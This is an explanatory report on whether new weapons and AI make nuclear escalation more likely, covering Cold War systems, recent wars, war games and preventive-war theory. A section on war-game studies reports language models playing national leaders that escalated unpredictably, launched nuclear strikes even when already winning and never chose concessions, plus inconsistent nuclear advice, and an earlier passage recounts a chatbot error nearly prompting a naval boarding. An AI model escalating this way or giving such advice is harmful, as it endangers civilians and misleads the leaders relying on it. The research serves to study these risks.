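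Perimeter may have made Soviet leaders less likely to launch on a false alarm. Leaders who believed that retaliation would follow even if they died could wait to see whether any warheads landed. But the system also made it more likely that an accident would be mistaken for an attack, because an accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might have set off the sensors and cut off communication with the general staff at the same time. As with the 100 launchers, two safeguards offer much less protection if one event can defeat both.

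Perimeter fits Horowitz's theory well. Green and Long found that Soviet leaders were not confident that they could always retaliate, and Perimeter was meant to address that fear. It did not use machine learning. A modern version that did might recognise an attack more accurately, but its builders would still have no data from a real nuclear attack to train it on.

### What human control guarantees

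In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a joint political statement, not a treaty, and it neither provided for inspections nor defined control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) says it addressed most people's first fear, that leaders might let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. In the view of AI Frontiers, the two leaders agreed easily because neither would have considered doing that anyway.

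Other commitments go further in some respects. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Its defence law for the 2025 financial year also calls for human control. Britain and France have said they will not use AI for key nuclear decisions. Russia has not joined the Biden-Xi statement, though it was reportedly discussing a shared commitment with Washington and Beijing in November 2026. Perry World House notes that governments have not formally renounced launches by algorithm.

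A rule that requires a human decision is worth having because, if governments follow it, no program can start a war by launching a missile without a person's consent. But that person may still have wrong information, too little time or no way to check what a program has reported. The word "informing" in the American policy therefore matters because it extends the policy beyond the final order to warning and intelligence.

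In the case of the Chinese ship, for example, a person asked the chatbot a question, a person circulated the report, and other people prepared the operation. Biddle writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that the error happened "under direct human supervision". People prevented the boarding by going back to the underlying evidence.

Commitments about human control are also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from outside how much a decision depends on software, and no government will let a rival examine its launch software. Horowitz proposes easier steps, including an agreement to share information about accidents with autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Each country can also act alone by labelling intelligence that AI helped produce and requiring someone other than its author to check the original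 evidence before armed forces act on it.

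## Did new weapons cause escalation in past and recent conflicts?

A weapon causes an escalation only if the escalation would not have happened without it. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. South Asian Voices, an online magazine about the region's security, points out that Pakistan's army used an old plan, and that Pakistan had wanted to draw the world into the Kashmir dispute since before it had the bomb. The timing alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the bomb made Pakistan bolder.

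New technology can be the primary cause of escalation, by putting leaders under pressure they would not otherwise have felt. It can be a means for leaders who have already decided to escalate and will use whatever works. Or it can change how a conflict unfolds, for instance by making it harder to tell who attacked whom.

Escalation is also hard to measure. In *Evaluating Escalation*, Lin-Greenberg (2023) notes that drones and cyberattacks have made it harder to decide what counts as escalation. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. The absence of a pilot may therefore have made the United States less likely to retaliate, but it may also have made Iran more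 likely to shoot.

### Talmadge's Cold War cases

In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge tests the role of technology in escalation. She distinguishes deliberate from inadvertent escalation, and more intense fighting from fighting that spreads to new fronts. She argues that leaders who want to escalate look for technology that will let them, and that technology matters more in inadvertent escalation, especially if it seems to give an advantage to whoever strikes first.

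Her best-documented case is MC 48, a strategy NATO adopted in December 1954. It called for using nuclear weapons from the start of a war with the Soviet Union, although the technology was still rudimentary. As the weapons improved and the plan became more practical, governments grew more cautious about it. Threats and technology, in her words, "moved in opposite directions". If new weapons had driven the policy, the threats should have grown as the weapons improved.

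Her other two cases concern precision targeting and attacks on command and control (Grauer, 2020, *Article Review 137*). Across the three cases, she found that these technologies alone rarely created a reason to escalate. Leaders had chosen to develop them, and the technologies could then speed up pressures from politics or military planning.

The dates support her on both. In July 1980 President Carter signed a directive that gave more weight to targeting Soviet leaders and command posts. The accurate Pershing II arrived three years later and the MX missile six years later. In November 1984 NATO adopted a plan for conventional strikes far behind the front, partly to avoid using nuclear weapons early. The radar aircraft meant to find many of the targets had not yet flown. But Soviet commanders worried about the equipment before it arrived. That same year Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of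 the Soviet general staff, warned that new conventional weapons were becoming almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction.

Talmadge concludes that technology is probably an intervening variable, meaning it passes on or strengthens the effect of another cause. She calls it "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation".

### How much does "necessary" concede?

A weapon that is necessary for an escalation passes the test at the start of this section, because the escalation would not have happened without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders want to escalate in 20 of 100 wars, and that they do so in 2 of those 20 without a certain weapon and in 6 with it. Nobody escalates in the other 80 wars, with or without the weapon. Politics determines which wars are at risk, and the weapon is never enough by itself, but it triples the number of escalations.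 Talmadge could therefore be right about what drives escalation, and new weapons could still make a global war much more likely.

Her method also has limits. She studied only three cases, and she chose them rather than drawing them at random. Even if they had been a random sample, and technology had been the main driver of escalation in none of them, it could still be the main driver in up to about 63% of all cases. At that rate, a random sample of three would have about a 5% chance of including no such case.

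None of the cases was a war between the superpowers, either. We can learn what governments intended from their war plans, but we can't tell how frightened commanders would have acted once missiles were hitting their radars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the absence of a superpower war does not mean the risk was low, since leaders de-escalated under great pressure during the Cold War.

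Another possible reading of MC 48 is that leaders became cautious because they feared retaliation, as Soviet weapons were improving along with NATO's. If so, technology did shape the policy, but towards restraint. In *Emerging Technologies and International Stability*, Sechser, Narang and Talmadge allow for such effects. They expect new technologies to be stabilising in some conditions and destabilising in others, and they accept that ballistic and cruise missiles may have added to the pressure to strike first.

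Grauer also objects that this research usually examines one technology at a time, while armed forces are likely to use several together. A government might be able to manage a cyberattack or a hypersonic missile alone, but if it lost its communications just as missiles appeared, it could reasonably fear an all-out attack.

### When one radar does two jobs

The physicist James Acton makes the best case that weapons can create an unintended nuclear danger. He studies entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors or communications, or depend on systems that conventional weapons can destroy. Acton (2018) notes that some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and conventional brigades, which suggests that the two may share command systems. He also finds that the United States, Russia and China all appear to plan to attack entangled targets with conventional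 weapons during a conventional war.

American warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. In a war in Europe, Russia might blind them to help its conventional missiles get past NATO's defences, but the United States would also lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack. It would have to guess whether Russia had intended that, and wartime fears would influence its guess.

This is inadvertent escalation, and it fits poorly with the idea that leaders escalate because they want to. Human choices still matter, since someone chose to use one satellite for two purposes and someone else chose to attack it. But calling the cause "political" explains little if those choices lead to a nuclear war that neither government sought.

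Talmadge's view is closer to Acton's than her 2019 conclusion suggests. In an earlier article, she argued that a conventional war with the United States could threaten China's ability to retaliate, and that China might see limited nuclear use as its least bad response, despite its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. She attributed the danger partly to the military threat and partly to how pessimistic leaders become in wartime. She and Acton disagree mainly about how often technology would matter this much.

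One real attack on an entangled target did not lead to nuclear escalation. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that warns of ballistic missiles. American officials told Ukraine they were worried about such attacks. But this was an easier test than a war with the United States would be. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had little reason to think it would follow with a nuclear strike, and Russia had other radars and satellites.

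### Three recent episodes

Recent fighting offers evidence that Cold War plans could not, because new weapons hit real targets in conflicts involving nuclear powers.

| Episode | Technology | Political decision | Escalation | Step not taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, autumn 2022 | Guided rockets and satellite intelligence | Russia annexed land that it was losing | Nuclear threats and a large call-up of troops | Nuclear use |
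| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | Cruise missiles, armed drones and conventional ballistic missiles | India punished Pakistan for a terrorist attack | Strikes on air bases across Pakistan | Ground invasion or an attack on nuclear forces |
| Russian bomber bases, June 2025 | Cheap drones hidden in trucks | Ukraine struck aircraft that were bombing its cities | Damage to nuclear-capable bombers deep inside Russia | Nuclear retaliation |

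### The alarm of autumn 2022

Putin made nuclear threats from the first week of the war in Ukraine. On 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion began, he put Russia's nuclear forces on what he called a "special combat duty regime", which many took as a warning to NATO to stay out.

Fear that Russia would use nuclear weapons was greatest that autumn. In September Ukraine recaptured much of the Kharkiv region, and Russian troops around the city of Kherson risked being trapped against the Dnipro river. Putin called up 300,000 men, said his nuclear threats were not a bluff and annexed four Ukrainian regions that his army only partly held. Trinkunas and Lin say the Biden administration was seriously concerned that Russia would use battlefield nuclear weapons.

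In 2022, American guided rockets and intelligence helped Ukraine push Russian troops back by hitting the bridges and ammunition depots those troops depended on. But the danger of nuclear escalation came from Russia losing ground that Putin had just declared to be Russian, and it would probably have been similar if Ukraine had won with ordinary artillery. Russia's nuclear threats served a political aim. In November, Russia withdrew from Kherson instead of using nuclear weapons.

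Satellites may also have helped limit the alarm. The Loop's *Using emerging technology for escalation management* argues that satellite images can be used to check nuclear threats against what armed forces are actually doing. American officials said that autumn that they saw no sign of Russia preparing to use nuclear weapons, which gave them a reason not to raise the readiness of their own. However, a satellite that can photograph a storage site still can't show what leaders have decided. *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Transform, but Do Not Lift, the Fog of War* (Kunertova and Herzog, 2025) concludes from the war in Ukraine that new technologies have changed the uncertainty of war without removing it.

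Trinkunas and Lin relay the political scientist Janice Stein's argument that Putin's threats kept Washington unsure whether he would use nuclear weapons, which led it to be clearer about the limits on the weapons it would send. American supplies slowed, so Ukraine put more effort into its own cruise missiles and heavy drones. In this case, nuclear threats spurred work on new technology rather than resulting from it.

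### Drones at the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones that its security service had smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials thought about 20 were hit and about 10 of those were destroyed. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine.

Ukraine had no missile that could reach Belaya, so it could not have carried out this attack without small drones. The technology therefore counts as a cause of the attack. But Ukraine had wanted to stop these bombers for years, because Russia used them to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities.

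The bombers were also an entangled target, as they can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published nuclear policy allows nuclear use if an enemy attack on military sites would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. Putin did not invoke that policy, perhaps partly because most of Russia's long-range warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, so losing some bombers did not threaten its ability to retaliate. A similar attack on China, which has a much smaller arsenal, might look more dangerous to its leaders, particularly if it hit missile launchers.

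On 6 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine and called this retaliation. It had fired more drones, 472, on the night before the attack on its bombers, so it is difficult to say whether Russia had escalated or was only describing its usual attacks as retaliation.

The episode still suggests an indirect risk. If limits on old weapons lead a country to develop new ones, its allies may lose some of their ability to prevent escalation. Washington could restrain Ukraine's use of American missiles but had less say over drones that Ukraine built itself, and the White House said Trump did not know about the attack beforehand.

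### Did overconfidence start the war?

New weapons might also affect escalation through leaders' beliefs about them. Favaro and Williams (2023), in *False Sense of Supremacy*, argue that emerging technologies made Russia overconfident before it invaded Ukraine. When those technologies largely failed to bring victory, Russia relied more on nuclear weapons and threats. They think this reliance could grow after the war if Russia's conventional forces are left weak.

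On this account, even a disappointing missile could help cause a war if the leaders who own it think it will bring a quick victory. In the formula D × w × g + f, such a belief would raise w, the chance that a crisis turns into fighting. The theory fits Tracy's finding that combat corrects exaggerated ideas about new missiles, and it implies that the most dangerous time is before anyone has used them.

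It is hard to prove that new weapons encouraged Russia to invade Ukraine. Russian leaders expected a quick victory, but they also misjudged how hard Ukrainians would fight, how the West would react and how good their own army was. Their initial plan depended on tanks, airborne troops and the collapse of Ukraine's government, not on hypersonic missiles. Russia might have made the same mistake with only older weapons.

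Putin raised the alert level of his nuclear forces on the fourth day of the war, before anyone could know how badly it would go, which is a problem for the second half of the theory. His nuclear threats were therefore partly meant to keep NATO out and not just a response to failure. The threats of autumn 2022 fit the theory better, since they followed major defeats.

### Four days in May

On 22 April 2025 terrorists killed 26 tourists at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May struck nine sites it linked to terrorism. The four days of fighting that followed were the most serious military crisis between the two countries in decades. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructs the fighting in *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025).

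India and Pakistan used several weapons against each other for the first time. India fired cruise missiles, Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles, and both used drones to cause damage.

India had also used force after terrorist attacks in 2016 and 2019, so these weapons did not create its wish to retaliate. According to South Asian Voices, Prime Minister Modi regretted in 2019 that India did not yet have the French Rafale fighter, but he had ordered air strikes without it. By 2025 India had Rafales, and at least one was probably among the aircraft it lost on the first day.

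New weapons widened India's choice of targets. India hit places in Pakistani Punjab that it had not attacked since the 1971 war, and neither side's pilots appear to have crossed the border. Without long-range missiles, India would have had to risk flying aircraft over Pakistan, settle for targets near the border or do nothing.

Drones also confused the argument over who was escalating. According to India, Pakistan sent drones and missiles against 15 places on the night of 7–8 May, and Indian drones then attacked air defences in Pakistan, including a radar in Lahore. Pakistan denied having attacked, so, as Clary points out, the Pakistani public saw India's reply as new aggression rather than retaliation. Some members of Pakistan's elite privately complained that their government should already have hit back. A government can deny sending drones more easily than bombers, but the denial may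 lead its own people to demand revenge.

Each air-defence radar that India destroyed also left Pakistan more exposed to a bigger strike later. On the night of 9–10 May India attacked at least 11 military sites, using decoy drones, drones that home in on radar signals and several types of missile. Grauer thinks researchers neglect this kind of combination.

The fighting stopped the same day, with fewer than 200 people dead. Both sides accepted a ceasefire after calls from US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and two conversations between senior Indian and Pakistani officers on a military hotline. Clary doubts that either side could have been sure "whose turn it was" by then, so each had an excuse to continue.

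*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, draws on the group's earlier work on how such crises end. It stresses each side's confidence that the other will not force it into a humiliating defeat or use nuclear weapons. Technology may also have helped end the crisis. Indian defences stopped most of what Pakistan fired, leaving India little visible damage to avenge, and Pakistan could tell its public that it had shot down Indian jets.

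### Did India strike nuclear sites?

During the crisis, rumours spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. Clary finds minimal evidence for this. The claim rests on false social media posts about radiation leaks and on unclear videos, at least one of which came from a different conflict. India's air force denied the strike.

India hit Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad. The base is in the same military district as the Strategic Plans Division, which handles Pakistan's nuclear planning, but the division's offices are more than a kilometre away. Clary concludes that India may have been knocking on doors, but "remained several doors away from the nuclear one".

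Pakistani commanders' beliefs matter as much as India's intentions. Indian media reported intercepted messages suggesting that Pakistan feared India would attack its command systems next. If the reports are accurate, they support Acton's argument, because a conventional strike near a nuclear headquarters raised the fear he describes. But they come from one side's press, and Clary considers the evidence too weak to show how Pakistan understood the strike.

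American officials were alarmed too, but by earlier intelligence. CNN reports that they received it on the morning of 9 May in Washington, before India hit the Nur Khan base. Clary suggests they may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear forces, but nobody has confirmed either. The next morning, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. About three hours later, the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

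A technical fault could have made that night much worse. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan, where it crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. If a missile had gone astray on 10 May 2025 and hit Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, its officers would have found it much harder to believe it was an accident.

South Asian Voices warned in a review of Talmadge's article that technology might play a larger role between India and Pakistan than it did in the Cold War. The two countries share a contested border, and Pakistan is weaker, so even a modest improvement in India's weapons can make Pakistan fear a first strike. The fighting in 2025 partly supports this warning. It began, and partly ended, for political reasons, but missiles and drones carried it further into Pakistan than the 2019 crisis had gone.

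Clary expects the setbacks on each side to shape what they buy next. In August 2025 Pakistan announced a new army rocket force.

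## What do war games show about technology and escalation?

War games let researchers keep a crisis the same and change only the technology, which they can't do in a real conflict. They give a weapon to some teams, withhold it from others and compare the teams' decisions. Researchers can also use games to study events that have almost no precedent. *Evidence of the unthinkable*, an experimental war game on specialised nuclear weapons, quotes the British defence official Michael Quinlan, who pointed out that we have no data since 1945 on what might follow the use of a nuclear weapon.

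Survey experiments use the same method, but each person typically answers alone and quickly. In a war game, a group can argue over a decision for hours, which is closer to how a cabinet works. The drawback is that a team of five people provides only one result. League and Dawson (2026) say in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that most war games have few runs and many uncontrolled variables.

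### A way into the enemy's nuclear command

For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams. Most players were American, and they ranged from students to senior officials. About 16% had nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first crisis, an equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and seized control there. In the second, more serious crisis, the neighbour invaded and was considering a pre-emptive nuclear strike.

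The researchers told some teams, chosen at random, that they had a cyber exploit, a way to break into the enemy's nuclear command system and stop the enemy from launching weapons. They told other teams that the enemy could do this to them. They told the remaining teams both things or neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
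|---|---|---|
| Had an exploit | 41% | 21% |
| Had an exploit and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. If fear drove escalation, the vulnerable teams should have been the quickest to attack. Many vulnerable players said their weakness made them more careful, and some doubted that their own weapons would work.

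At most about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so these percentages depend on small numbers. But if exploits made no difference and half the teams had one, then even with only eight nuclear attacks, the chance that all of them would come from teams with an exploit would be about 1 in 256. The difference between 21% and 11%, however, could easily be luck.

In the second crisis, more than 80% of the teams that had the exploit used it, and about 30% of the teams without one included one in their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams that described a counterforce campaign, 19 combined a cyberattack with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only 4 left out the cyberattack. Although the researchers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical, equally uncertain terms, players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the enemy's. This supports Favaro and Williams's argument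 that overconfidence in new technology is dangerous.

Some vulnerable teams created a different danger when they automated their nuclear forces or let lower-ranking commanders decide when to fire, to make sure they could retaliate. This fits Horowitz's theory that governments with insecure forces will take more risks with automation. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the enemy attacked only the command system. If it had faced a team that used its cyber exploit to prevent a nuclear strike, those commanders could have responded with nuclear weapons.

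The game could not show this happening, because teams wrote their plans without a live opponent. To test the worst case, Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. In later work, Schneider (2026) argues that the danger depends on how a country builds its network. A single central hub is efficient but gives an enemy a tempting target, while a complicated network makes accidents and misunderstandings more likely.

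### Losing a drone instead of a pilot

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the drone's lack of a crew could explain the difference. In the war games, national security professionals planned a response to an enemy shooting down an American military aircraft. The aircraft had a crew in some games and was a drone in others, with everything else the same.

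Players who lost a drone chose more restrained responses, and a survey experiment with military officers supported the result. According to Lin-Greenberg, this is because losing a drone causes less anger and creates less need to weaken the enemy or protect a reputation for toughness. New technology can therefore make a crisis easier to control.

But governments may send drones where they would not risk a pilot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crewed flights lead to two shootdowns a decade, each with a 10% chance of starting a fight, while drones lead to ten, each with a 3% chance. Using drones would then raise the expected number of fights from 0.2 to 0.3 a decade. In the formula D × w × g + f, drones would lower w but raise D proportionally more.

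Neither game tested hypersonic missiles or AI. A missile that could destroy command posts might tempt leaders as the cyber exploit tempted players. But players liked the exploit partly because they thought it was covert and less likely to cause escalation, and nobody would think that about a missile strike on a command post.

There is little experimental evidence on how AI affects people's nuclear decisions. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz in which automated systems could make nuclear threats more believable by leaving people with less control. That might strengthen deterrence, but it would also reward governments for giving up a safeguard. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental games on AI and notes that a recent exercise on AI in nuclear command was not designed as an experiment.

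### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have more results from games in which AI programs replace the players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five language models, the programs behind chatbots, in charge of countries in a simulated conflict. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to get into arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

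Payne, of King's College London, ran a more detailed simulation with three newer models, which have since been superseded. They played 21 games as the leaders of two invented superpowers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both sides declared what they intended to do and chose an action, which did not have to match the declaration. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear actions had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme by accident, and the other side could not tell when this had happened.

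Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). This figure is based on how far up the scale of actions a side went. Two of the actions ranked above a limited strike are threats, so the figure may include games in which nobody fired a weapon. The table gives each model's results. Each model's total of 14 games counts its game against itself twice, and the win rates exclude that game.

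| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | All-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated in response to nuclear threats and strikes only 25% of the time.

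GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike 17% of the time without a deadline and every time with one. Both of its all-out nuclear wars were accidents, as it had chosen a lower level each time. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

This is weaker evidence about short warning times than it may seem, because the deadline in these games was a final turn, at which the side with less territory lost. That gave a losing model a reason to gamble before then, but it did not shorten the time for each decision. The scenarios also differed in other ways, as Payne acknowledges. In one scenario with a deadline, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would destroy the player's government and that "all options must be considered".

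The scoring also encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Models did not see the numbers behind each action, but they could see the results of earlier turns. In a real crisis, escalation can also cost a country allies or strengthen the enemy's resolve. The simulation therefore cannot show how often models would escalate without such a direct reward.

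### One model, very different results

League and Dawson ran a game with fewer instructions, in which AI players could set their own goals and describe any move they liked. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a border dispute. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

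In this small test, changing the goal affected escalation more than adding a new weapon did, which fits Talmadge's view that leaders' aims usually drive escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't know whether their first two versions were calmer than Payne's games because players could freely choose their goals or because they could freely choose their moves.

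Goals can't be the whole explanation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models to help a country win a board game against an enemy that could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Five models launched a nuclear attack in most runs under every condition, even when their side was already certain to win.

Language changed the results for some of the other models. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English but none in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to do all its analysis in English, the rate rose to 93%. When the prompt told it to analyse in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. The goal and the possible moves stayed the same, so the difference probably comes from patterns the model learned in training.

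In the largest of these studies, by contrast, models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models across 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, asking every question five times. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat in 8% to 22% of answers but nuclear use in less than 2%.

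GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare their methods.

| Study | Task | GPT-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a superpower for up to 40 turns | Limited nuclear strike or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a superpower for up to 12–20 turns | Limited nuclear strike or higher in every game |
| Touchent, in English | Choose the last move against an enemy that can't retaliate | Nuclear launch in every run |
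| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Nuclear use in less than 2% of answers |

Part of this difference comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games had about 31, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of the games would include it. A 9% chance would be enough to reach 95%. But the number of decisions can't explain Touchent's results, because each run had only one. The task itself must matter a great deal, so none of these percentages measures how likely a model is to choose nuclear war in general.

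Models' choices also depend on which country they are advising. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, the average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This isn't necessarily bias, since real countries have different nuclear policies. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an informal test of newer models, found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. The effect did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, so even models from the same company can behave differently.

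### What carries over to a real crisis

Human players know that nobody will die, so they may be more willing than real leaders to use nuclear weapons. The 9% of teams that used them in the second cyber crisis is therefore not an estimate of what governments would do. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because all the teams knew the game wasn't real. League and Dawson add that games encourage players to act, whereas real leaders can often wait.

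The lack of real danger in a game weakens even the comparison between groups. Because the players are not very afraid, the game is a poor test of whether fear makes people strike first. It is probably a better test of overconfidence. The cyber game is therefore good evidence that a new advantage can tempt leaders, but weaker evidence that a new vulnerability will not frighten them into attacking.

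Language models raise a different problem because they are not substitutes for frightened people. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could respond more aggressively than human experts to a crisis between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues did not put their own questions to human experts, so their results can't show whether models recommend nuclear threats more often than people would. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no war game using language models should influence policy without an auditable case that it is safe to rely on. One concern is that a model may both choose a country's moves and decide their results, so a tendency to escalate could affect both.

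No government has said it would let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have promised human control. The studies are therefore more relevant to AI that advises leaders than to AI that makes launch decisions. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) worry that AI will overwhelm leaders with information and make their existing errors of judgement worse.

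Inconsistent advice from AI models may matter as much as aggressive advice. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, models gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave both nuclear options (threats or use) and non-nuclear ones in response to 42% of those questions. If five officers each asked that model the same question, some could receive nuclear advice and others not, and an officer who asked only once would have no way of knowing that the advice varied.

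## Could fear of falling behind prompt an attack?

A government that expects to be weaker later can start a war even in calm times, with no false alarm. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, as Fearon notes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). His view is extreme, and the count of major wars described earlier put the share of preventive wars much lower.

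Fearon asked why the two sides don't make a deal instead of fighting. War harms both of them, so there should be some way of dividing whatever they are quarrelling over that both prefer to war. He explains preventive war as a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. The declining state may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

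In 1914, for example, Russia could have promised not to push Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans once the Russian army had grown, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this problem alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it did make them more willing to risk war.

### How large a decline is enough?

Suppose Red and Blue divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and Red is in decline. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize for good. Four numbers matter:

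- **p** is Red's chance of winning a war now;
- **Δ** is how far that chance will fall by the next period, after which it stays the same;
- **c** is what a war costs Red in every period from then on;
- **δ** is the weight Red gives each period compared with the one before, between 0 and 1.

The most Blue can do to prevent a war is to give Red the whole prize today. From the next period on, Blue will offer only what Red could then get by fighting, which is p − Δ − c. War now is worth (p − c)/(1 − δ) to Red, and peace is worth at most 1 + δ(p − Δ − c)/(1 − δ). Red therefore attacks when

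**δΔ > (1 − δ)(1 − p + c)**

The term Δ on the left is what Red loses in every later period by waiting, and 1 − p + c on the right is the most that Blue can give Red today beyond the value of fighting.

If δ is 0.9, p is 0.6 and c is 0.2, a fall in p of about 0.07 is enough to make war better than peace for Red. With a fall of 0.2, war is worth 4 to Red and peace at most 2.8. A permanent equal split would be worth 5 to each side, so both would prefer it to war, which would be worth only 2 to Blue if Blue had the same costs as Red. But Blue could demand 0.8 of the prize as soon as it was stronger, so Red has no reason to believe that an equal split would last.

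| Case (p = 0.6) | δ | c | Fall in Red's chance that makes an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.2 | about 0.07 |
| Costlier war | 0.9 | 0.4 | about 0.09 |
| Leaders who care less about the future | 0.5 | 0.2 | none possible |
| Nuclear retaliation | 0.9 | 10 | none possible |

Patient leaders are more likely to attack in this situation, because they give more weight to the years of weakness ahead. The speed of the decline also matters. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that war comes when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides can together save by not fighting. In the starting case, Red would attack if its chance of winning were about to fall by 0.3 at once, but not if it were about to fall by 0.03 in each of ten periods.

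In the last row, a cost of 10 stands for nuclear retaliation. Under the formula, Red's chance would then have to fall by 1.16 to prompt an attack, but it can't fall by more than 0.6. War would be worth −9.4 a period to Red, whereas losing the entire prize would be worth 0. If Blue has a credible second strike, Red has no motive for a preventive attack.

Fearon points out that a rising state can also avoid preventive war by giving away some of its new strength, and European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. In Chadefaux's model in *Bargaining over power* (2011), where both sides are fully informed, shifts in power never lead to war if the two can negotiate over the sources of that power. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises work with Alexandre Debs on shifts that come from military investment. They find that if a rival can see the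 investment clearly, it will threaten to attack, and the investor will hold back. Preventive war over such shifts therefore requires uncertainty about what the other side is building.

### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until August 1949, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually catch up. If fear of decline were enough to cause a war, it should have caused one then.

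Some people did want to attack the Soviet Union, or threaten to. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and deterrence, that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes. Russell mostly argued for threatening war to make Moscow agree to international control of atomic weapons, though he accepted that the threat might lead to war. In August 1950 the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should become "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned it. A week later the air force suspended the head of its Air War College, Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic sites in a week if ordered.

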